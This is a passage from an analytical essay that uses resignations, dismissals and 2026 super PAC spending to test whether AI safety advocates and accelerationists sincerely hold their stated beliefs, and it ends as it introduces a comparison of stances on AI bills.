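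Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, left on the same day as Leike. According to Getahun, he had been in limbo at the company since he tried to remove Altman the previous November. Within weeks he had started another company, Safe Superintelligence, to build superintelligence, which many safety advocates want to prohibit. He also kept his stake in OpenAI. Celebrity Net Worth, reporting on the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, put Sutskever's fortune above Jamaica's annual output. He may have cared deeply about safety when he left, but he could have made the same choices if he cared only about money.

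### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He had joined after his doctorate and had worked on chatbot flattery and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote, as quoted by the news site PWS, "I've achieved what I wanted to here". Someone who thinks his work is finished has less to lose by leaving, so the resignation would be only moderate evidence even if the value of his shares were public. In the published extracts, he does not call for a particular policy.

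Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic that September drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced on X that neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and denied that this was a marketing stunt.

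Coxon had never owned the equity that Axios' headline credited him with giving up. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and shares there begin to vest after six. He gave up the shares he would have received if he had stayed, and neither he nor Anthropic has published their value. They may have been worth a good deal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that the company hoped to list on the stock market as early as mid-October at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, put the valuation at $1.3 trillion when it listed in November.

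The timing of Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of his sincerity than the amount he gave up. He could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then resigned with the same speech. Someone who wanted both money and fame would probably have waited, unless he thought a warning before the listing would attract enough extra attention to justify losing the shares.

Coxon did attract attention, but he could not have counted on it. Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's announcement drew about 1 million views, Leike's 6.1 million, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. In August, someone judging from the earlier cases would have expected a week of modest coverage. Coxon's later fame counts toward the benefit b only to the extent that he foresaw it.

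He also kept his shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might benefit from harm to Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI more harshly, writing that many people there had not absorbed what was at stake. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, and as warning that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would probably lower the value of his remaining shares. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he was due to testify in October before New York's City Council, which was considering a package of AI safeguards.

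Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, though weaker than Kokotajlo's. He gave up shares he had not yet earned, and he had spent most of his short career making models more capable. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would under pressure.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports (2026), in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, reported that he called the company's culture "broken" and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. He has not said publicly what he gave up by leaving. After Kokotajlo's refusal, OpenAI had promised to stop threatening its critics' vested shares, so Robinson could presumably speak out and keep his. That change gave employees more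 freedom to speak, but it also made their criticism weaker evidence of conviction because they had less to lose.

### Why a dismissal is weaker evidence

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

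The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Even if their account is accurate, the dismissals are weaker evidence of their convictions than resignations would have been. A person who resigns chooses the loss, but a dismissed employee chose only to take a risk, and may have hoped to keep both her job and her principles. If she thought there was a 5% chance that talking to an outsider would lose her $2 million in shares, she accepted an expected loss of $100,000, even though she later lost the full amount. If she regarded the conversation as an ordinary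 part of her job, as Korbak says he did, she may not have thought she was risking anything.

Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts of a dismissal, since the employee would rather be seen as a whistleblower and the employer would rather show that she broke the rules. Outsiders who can't see the investigation have no good way to tell which account is right.

A dismissal reveals little about what a person will do next, as an earlier case shows. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking information. He said the information was not confidential and that the real cause was a memo to the board about the company's poor security. He then founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. His income now depends on AI's success, though he may still believe it is dangerous.

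### Leaving, joining and staying

The day before OpenAI announced the three dismissals, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio had stayed in academia when many colleagues went to work for such companies, so he was asking others to give up what he had already forgone. But a young researcher who takes his advice may lose shares and have no other job to go to, while Bengio, as an eminent professor, can keep his post whatever he writes.

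Many prominent safety advocates have instead joined AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the camp's largest institutional donor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Religion News Service reports that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and helped fund the company. Joe Carlsmith followed that November after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research into how much danger advanced AI might pose. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

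The commercial-interest view predicts moves like these, because the companies pay well and their shares have risen. But sincere people might make them too, if they thought they could make the most dangerous technology in the world a little safer, so we can't tell from the moves alone who is sincere.

Carlsmith's account is relevant to whether leading safety advocates join AI companies once they stop worrying about extinction, because he joined one while still worried about AI. His old team had summarised the ideas it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and in the post announcing his move he called that focus prescient. His move therefore does not show what he would want if the danger disappeared.

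In Coxon's view, people join Anthropic and stay because they understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. He had moved there from OpenAI because of the company's reputation, but after a few months he decided that no company could be trusted with the task.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with almost everything he said, but not with his decision to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.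 Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger and Marks took a risk by making these statements, which contradicted any reassuring story that Anthropic might have wanted to tell investors, weeks before the company hoped to list its shares. The statements are unlikely to have been marketing. Talk of extinction may make the company's product sound powerful, but a company would rarely choose to advertise that it has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build.

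Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that his industry will kill everyone needs a good reason to keep working in it. Hubinger may have one, since alignment research is an attempt to reduce that risk. He also has a salary and probably shares, which make the reason easier to accept. The model allows for both motives, and Hubinger himself might not know how much each matters.

If many safety advocates followed Bengio's advice, friends and donors would start to reward resignations, so each resignation would be weaker evidence of conviction. Observers would also think worse of those who stayed, including researchers who believed their work was reducing the danger. A boycott might still slow the companies down, but it would make a person's sincerity harder to judge from their career.

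### The departures that nobody hears about

AI companies do not publish how many employees with safety concerns join, leave or stay, and newspapers report only the dramatic departures. Lichtenberg lists only five notable departures between May 2023 and September 2026: Hinton, Leike, Sutskever, Sharma and Coxon. By contrast, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for slowing development. Most of them presumably still work in the industry.

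The five names alone don't show that people who fear AI usually quit. The following figures are invented to illustrate why. Suppose 5,000 people work at the leading companies and 1,000 of them, or 20%, seriously fear extinction. Ten of those 1,000, or 1%, resign in public. Two of the other 4,000 also do, perhaps to make a quarrel with a manager look principled.

| | Resign in public | Do not | Total |
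|---|---|---|---|
| Fear extinction | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Do not | 2 | 3,998 | 4,000 |
| Total | 12 | 4,988 | 5,000 |

Ten of the 12 people who resign, or 83%, are sincere, so a public resignation is strong evidence that the person is sincere. But only 1% of the frightened employees resign. Of the 4,988 who stay, 990 are frightened, or 19.8%, compared with 20% before anyone left. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from someone's decision to stay.

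OpenAI's exit agreements made this selection bias worse. Before May 2024, employees who left because they thought the company reckless and then signed the exit papers could not say so or explain their silence. William Saunders, who worked on the same team as Leike, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. An outsider could not tell whether he was withholding a serious warning or had nothing to add. For this reason, the early record probably contains too few protests, even though the press gives too much weight to the ones it does contain.

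Some people who leave quietly are not protesting. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho one day after he started a company. His vested OpenAI shares were still a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he worried about what would happen to them because he could not yet sell. He gave up a job but kept his stake, as people in the technology industry often do when they think they can do better elsewhere. Counting his departure as a sacrifice would be misleading.

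A larger audience does not make a warning more credible either. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon reached so many people partly because the public had already turned against data centres. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Sharma reached one hundredth as many people as Coxon but may have been just as sincere.

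The rarity of resignations is some evidence against the safety camp. The commercial-interest view predicts that sacrifices will be rare and that a new job or new shares will usually make up for them. This fits Leike and Sutskever fairly well. It also fits the OpenAI leavers who took the money and kept quiet, although most of them were probably not safety advocates, and few people would give up millions of dollars to be free to criticise a former employer.

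Some employees who left might have thought they could do more good with the money than with a public complaint. Effective altruists in particular often plan to give away much of what they earn. But OpenAI also made it harder to give. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* recounts that the company let employees donate shares in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped for years, which annoyed current and former staff. An employee who wanted to help a charity had to wait for a chance to sell.

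The view that the warnings are only a sales pitch cannot explain Kokotajlo's choice. He put most of his family's wealth at risk when he had no better job waiting and no one before him had been rewarded for doing the same. The view also has trouble explaining Coxon's choice. But two cases don't show that thousands of other people are sincere, least of all the executives who signed the extinction statement and kept their companies.

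### Why accelerationists have no comparable record

An accelerationist who wanted to make the same kind of sacrifice would have to be in a position where acting on her beliefs cost her money. For example, she might resign from Anthropic two months before her shares vested because she thought the company was too cautious. Or she might own a large stake in a company that keeps its models secret and campaign for a law forcing it to release them. No well-known accelerationist appears to have done anything like this.

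Guillaume Verdon lost his anonymity when Forbes revealed that he was Beff Jezos, and he may also have lost some privacy and peace of mind. But Forbes made that decision, so these losses are no better as evidence than being fired. Verdon also runs a start-up that designs computer chips for AI, and the publicity may have helped it.

Most accelerationists have rarely had to choose between money and their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI should advance faster can join, found or invest in AI companies, and will make money if the industry does well. Like the investor's gift to a campaign against regulation, these choices pay off whether or not the person is sincere.

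Safety advocates who work for AI companies can prove their convictions by giving up jobs or money. Accelerationists have no similar way to prove theirs, because working for an AI company is consistent with what they believe. Nearly all the evidence from careers is therefore about safety advocates. It can show that some of them are not pretending, but it would be unfair to conclude from it that accelerationists are less sincere.

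## Political money and broken alliances

The two camps' commitments to elections, unlike their career choices, can both be measured in dollars. Before the 2026 midterms, each camp acquired a network of super PACs, and together they spent about $61 million, nearly all of it on races for Congress.

### The two networks

Three households supplied $75 million of the roughly $81 million that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The nonprofit Build American AI runs issue campaigns alongside them.

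The network copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method: collect a very large sum, use it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and give generously to friends in both parties. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should lead, which in practice means one national standard in place of state laws.

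Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors and may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both. At the end of June, the organisation said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

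The networks' stated aims are closer than their rivalry suggests. According to a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both want some guardrails and protections for children online. They disagree mainly about preemption, though Public First's backers would accept a federal law that was stronger than the state laws it replaced.

The money went to these candidates, by the count in White's tracker, which covers the rival network in Citation Needed's *Public First*:

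| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

Alex Bores's race distorts both columns. He was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money against, and $13.2 million of the money Public First spent on Democrats went to support him. Across its other races, Public First spent more than twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats.

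### Who pays for Public First

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the second gift that both were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use either to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

Anthropic did not mention this condition in February. Journalists assumed that the money would buy election advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, the mistake had probably helped Public First by making it look able to compete with Leading the Future and letting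 it reassure nervous politicians without spending anything.

The law may have left Anthropic little choice, so the condition is poor evidence of self-restraint. It also restricts Public First Action less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep election work below half of its spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections within that limit. Without Anthropic, those donors would have had to pay for the education work too.

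Dario Amodei's personal gift of $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May had no such condition. In June four of his employees gave about $2.1 million more, including $400,000 from Jan Leike. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First took in about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC supporting Bores.

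Most of the network's election money came from undisclosed donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million by April. It sent Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more in the following quarter. Together, these transfers equal about two thirds of what the three super PACs spent. If Public First Action kept to the condition, none of this money came from Anthropic. Leading the Future did disclose the donors to its super PACs, and Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI companies to be transparent, was the one hiding its sources.

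An anonymous gift should be a good sign of conviction, but only to someone who knows who the donor is. The donor gets no applause, speaking invitations or gratitude from strangers, so the benefit b in the inequality is small. But the public can't tell whether she is a worried professor or a large shareholder in Anthropic.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores is a computer engineer and New York state assembly member who once worked for Palantir and says he left over its immigration work. He wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and then ran for the open congressional seat in Manhattan's 12th district. The seat is so safely Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the winner.

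Leading the Future spent first. It had put $1.1 million into attacking Bores by February, when Public First's Democratic arm spent $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Each side then spent more in response to the other. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, about $8.2 million against Bores and about $13.2 million for him. The total was more than two fifths of what they spent on primaries nationwide.

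Reported totals differ because other groups also spent money. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, counting all the super PACs that wanted an AI safety champion. One late backer, the cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, pledged about $3.5 million. He said he was responding to OpenAI's "threats to make examples of candidates".

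Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans funded the account that Think Big drew on to oppose Bores. The money supporting him is harder to trace. Jobs and Democracy's two main sources that spring were the Anthropic employees' gifts and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, so anonymous donors probably supplied most of the money for Bores. Under the terms of Anthropic's gift, the company's own money could not legally have gone to him, although reporters often wrote that Anthropic had spent $10 million or more on him.

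Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

But Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million and helped to elect Lasher, who agreed with its opponent. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Carson as saying before the vote that "We win either way" and that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too".

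This spending was absurd as an attempt to change one vote in Congress, but it makes more sense as a threat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on public policy at Google, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly signalling to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to know that anyone who led a push for AI rules without the industry's consent would become a target, and Public First wanted them to know that such a person would have help. In Fearon's terms, each side sank costs to prove its resolve, but observers still have to find out what each was fighting for.

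The threat may have backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supported Bores, but he also noticed that Leading the Future had said nothing to celebrate Bores's defeat.

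The candidates disagreed about what the fight was. Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that it was "one ideology versus another", and Carson spoke of two philosophical movements with wealthy supporters on each side. By early June, OpenAI employees had made 21 contributions to Bores's own campaign, worth $57,500, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. These much smaller gifts are some evidence for Bores's account, because if the race had been only a war between two companies, the employees would have been funding their own company's opponent.

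OpenAI's employees gave about $2,700 at a time, a small sum for a well-paid engineer. But they gave it to Bores, whom their company's president was spending millions to defeat, and they had no obvious way to profit from his victory. Anthropic's employees gave more in total, $186,000 across 56 contributions, but their donations are equally consistent with Schlossberg's account and Bores's.

### The November results

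Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and that most of the Republicans either network backed in November's closest races lost. Democrats won control of Congress.

Stan's title refers to a loss by Leading the Future. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to elect Darline Graham, a Republican, to the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. On the same night, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though the Republicans it backed had also done badly.

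By then Leading the Future had largely withdrawn from close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, and Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win may earn a donor goodwill in Congress, but it doesn't change who is elected. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

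That unspent balance fits a little awkwardly with Andreessen's claim that preventing AI from saving lives was a form of murder. Someone who believed this might be expected to spend everything he had raised, but he would also stop once he saw that the advertisements were making things worse. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future may also be saving for 2028. The next election should be better evidence of what donors believe than this one, because those who wanted only a return on their money now have good reason to stop giving.

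### Gifts that may pay for themselves

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their executives and their investors. It treats all of this money as one small industry's effort to choose its own rules, and makes no moral distinction between the two networks. This applies the commercial-interest view to both networks, and the sums involved make it hard to refute.

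An investor with $10 billion of AI shares who gives $25 million to a campaign against regulation recovers the money if friendlier laws raise the value of her shares by 0.25%. Andreessen and Horowitz run one of the largest investors in AI, and Brockman co-founded a company worth close to $1 trillion, so all three could have made the same donations without believing any of the manifesto.

Anthropic was also worth about $1 trillion when Campaign Legal Center wrote, so its $40 million in gifts came to 0.004% of its value. Even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing a law, the gifts would have been a sound investment if that law made the company 0.4% more valuable.

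Leading the Future and many journalists think the laws Anthropic wants would do that. Anthropic (2026) denied it in its February announcement, saying that the rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that they should bind only the developers of the most powerful models. This is a fair answer to the charge that it wants to shut out start-ups, because a bootlegger in Yandle's story would not benefit from a law that applied only to bootleggers.

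It is a weaker answer where larger competitors are concerned. A law requiring every leading laboratory to test its models costs least for those that already do. The same announcement also asked for tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which would hold back Chinese rivals at no cost to Anthropic. In July the company went further and said that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that sells such models could lose a great deal of money under such a law, but asking for the law costs little until it passes.

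Amodei's $1 million and his employees' gifts were their own money, but much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, so they gain if the rules benefit the company. There is therefore no good reason to attribute Andreessen's $25 million to self-interest and Amodei's gift to conscience.

Some of the safety camp's other patrons have the same problem, since Moskovitz, Tallinn and Larsen have all invested in Anthropic. Their investments don't make their warnings false, and they could lose money if governments slowed the whole industry. How much they risk depends on which laws they fund. An Anthropic shareholder risks very little by funding a campaign for transparency reports, while one who funds a campaign to ban superintelligence is trying to outlaw the company's main project. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants that ban.

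In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies, but that many may be "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

The single donation on record that is the best evidence of a real divide came from Michael Cohen, a little-known AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 under his own name. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's spending and that "The OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular." A university pays his salary, and $500,000 is a large sum for most researchers. Unless he owns undisclosed AI shares, he could not have profited from the donation.

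No comparable gift is known from the other side. Its large donors all stood to gain from the policies they funded, so, as with careers, their donations don't show whether they are sincere.

### Populists of the left and right

Money was only one thing the camps could give up. They could also lose friends, and both spent 2025 and 2026 rearranging theirs.

For about a decade, the safety camp's donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, think tanks, governments and AI laboratories to take extinction seriously. By 2026, many advocates had turned to the public instead. The Future of Life Institute was paying people to make videos about AI, and Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team in 2022, appeared in a popular one with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Yudkowsky also recorded a conversation with Sanders.

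The institute had already recruited Steve Bannon for its call to prohibit superintelligence. It then put together a broader declaration of policy priorities, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing". Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed.

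These people have different complaints about AI. Most care about jobs, children or the power of large companies, and the newspaper noted that they do not necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears. The Future of Life Institute agreed to headings that a trade unionist could campaign on, and nobody had to give up a principle to sign.

Public First launched advertisements in February for two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Blackburn had opposed the attempt in Congress to bar states from making AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), but The Spokesman-Review reported that the advertisements for her would feature her work on children's safety online. Leading the Future, on the opposing side, similarly promoted the Republican Chris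 Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior" in an advertisement that never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Support for Trump's party has lost the safety camp some goodwill on the left. One critic who replied to Transformer's article complained that Public First was paying for "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" and antagonising potential allies by spending in divisive Democratic primaries. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC for Senate races, although his few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans. Shultz (2026), *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, presents the timing as part of the company's effort to win over the Trump administration. If that is right, Brown donated to gain political favour for his company, and the donation is not evidence of his views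 on AI.

Advocates for fairness and civil rights in AI, whose field Torres places far from both camps, have gained least from the new coalition. Merve Hickok, president of one such group, the Center for AI & Digital Policy, complained that the large sums going to the two camps had polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from AI's effects on people's rights. The safety camp has found partners more easily among populists than among the scholars who criticise it.

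### The accelerationists' quarrel with the right

Andreessen, Brockman and Joe Lonsdale were major donors to Trump, and for a while the accelerationists could count on his party. The party then split over federal preemption of state AI laws. Conservatives who distrust technology companies and state legislators who dislike instructions from Washington refused to let the federal government override those laws.

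Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, is the clearest example. Early in 2026, the White House pressed him to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more transparent. He refused, denounced super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state senate, and won his race in June. Blackburn and Bannon had broken with the industry over the same question. Chris Stewart, who co-founded Public First, is a former Republican congressman from Utah.

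Leading the Future did not punish any of them. It spent $8.2 million against a Democrat and nothing against Republicans. Its funds also helped Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) found the fight over AI laws especially intense in that state. Part of the populist right left the accelerationists, who tried to keep the rest, so this looks much more like an unwanted loss than a deliberate sacrifice.

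Public First has also mostly avoided attacking its own side. It spent nothing against Democrats, and most of the $838,000 it spent against Republicans went to one Florida House race, where it was backing another Republican. Both networks evidently prefer spending money to win new allies over attacking existing ones.

### After the attack on Altman's home

The petrol bomb at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026 hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer have said he has a history of mental illness. Religion News Service reported that he had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview and named Yudkowsky as an influence.

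Yudkowsky condemned the attack, insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", and put some of the blame on accelerationists. Andreessen wrote the same day that preachers of "an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary language of "doomers".

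People gave up little by condemning the attack or making accusations about it. A safety advocate who failed to condemn a firebombing would have lost all her allies, so even a secret sympathiser would have condemned it. Andreessen had compared the safety camp to a cult in 2023 and was now financing a campaign to beat its candidates, so the attack gave him an opportunity to repeat his criticism to a larger audience. The attack left both camps angrier, but it did not force anyone to choose between their beliefs and their friends.

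### Kin or convenience

The two camps' political networks kept fighting each other even as the revolt against data centres threatened both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the camps were on the same side, they should have united against people who wanted no part of advanced AI, whose revolt was far more popular than anything the safety camp had proposed. Yet Carson was content to see the seat in Manhattan go to a man who wanted to stop data-centre construction, and safety advocates sided with Bannon and Sanders rather than seek a settlement with Andreessen.

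This is weak evidence against the two-faces thesis. It would be stronger if the choice had been harder. So far the coalition has asked its members to agree only on delay and accountability, not on a permanent ban. Even a longtermist who hopes to settle the galaxy eventually can support delay and accountability.

Safety advocates also show little sign of having left their old circle. Anthropic's chief executive and researchers are among the largest known donors to the campaign for AI safeguards. Both groups of guests at Brennan's parties still attend, which would be less likely if safety advocates had really replaced their old allies with outsiders.

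For now, these new alliances look like ones of convenience, made by people who probably mean what they say about the danger. Bannon and Sanders have worked with the safety camp while every partner wanted AI companies to slow down, and the partners have not yet had to find out whether they agree about anything else.

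## Whether stances were predictable across issues

Someone who knows that an American voter wants to ban handguns can usually guess her view of abortion, although neither opinion implies the other. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used the term "constraint" for the extent to which knowing one of a person's beliefs helps predict the others. He compared candidates for Congress with ordinary voters in 1958. The average association between positions on domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among voters, on a scale from 0 (one position does not help predict another) to 1 (one position predicts another perfectly). Converse also described constraint over time, meaning that when someone changes one belief, related beliefs should change too.

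If fear of catastrophe guides safety advocates, a person's view of the 2023 pause letter should predict their view of a state safety law two years later. But the pursuit of profit also makes stances predictable. A cigarette company's positions on tobacco taxes, advertising bans and warning labels are easy to predict from its financial interests alone. Predictable stances are therefore evidence of belief only on issues where a person's beliefs and financial interests would lead to different positions.

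### Eight issues

Almost everyone in the dispute took a side on California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, which at the time meant the next generation of models from a handful of companies. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and protect whistleblowers. If a developer broke these rules and its model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, the state's attorney general could have sued.

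Wiener narrowed the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it sorted models by size and cost but ignored where people used them, and so would not cover a small model used in a dangerous setting.

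A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require audits or create new liability for disasters. New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores said he took third-party audits out of RAISE because the industry refused to accept them.

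Two of the other issues are chip exports and the release of model weights. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is only about 30 words long. A professor could sign it without giving anything up, but the head of a leading laboratory would have been asking governments to outlaw his own main project. Altman had written that January that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence, and Meta had named a division after it.

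The main federal bill of 2026 is harder to assign to either side. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also replace state rules on the same subjects with one national standard. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced.

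In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on another bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. The FRONTIER Act is better for comparing stances because its text was public and people could react to it.

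### Who took which side

The table covers Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), three companies, Andreessen's firm, Elon Musk, and Encode. Encode grew out of the youth group that wrote the 2023 licensing letter with FLI, and it co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it.

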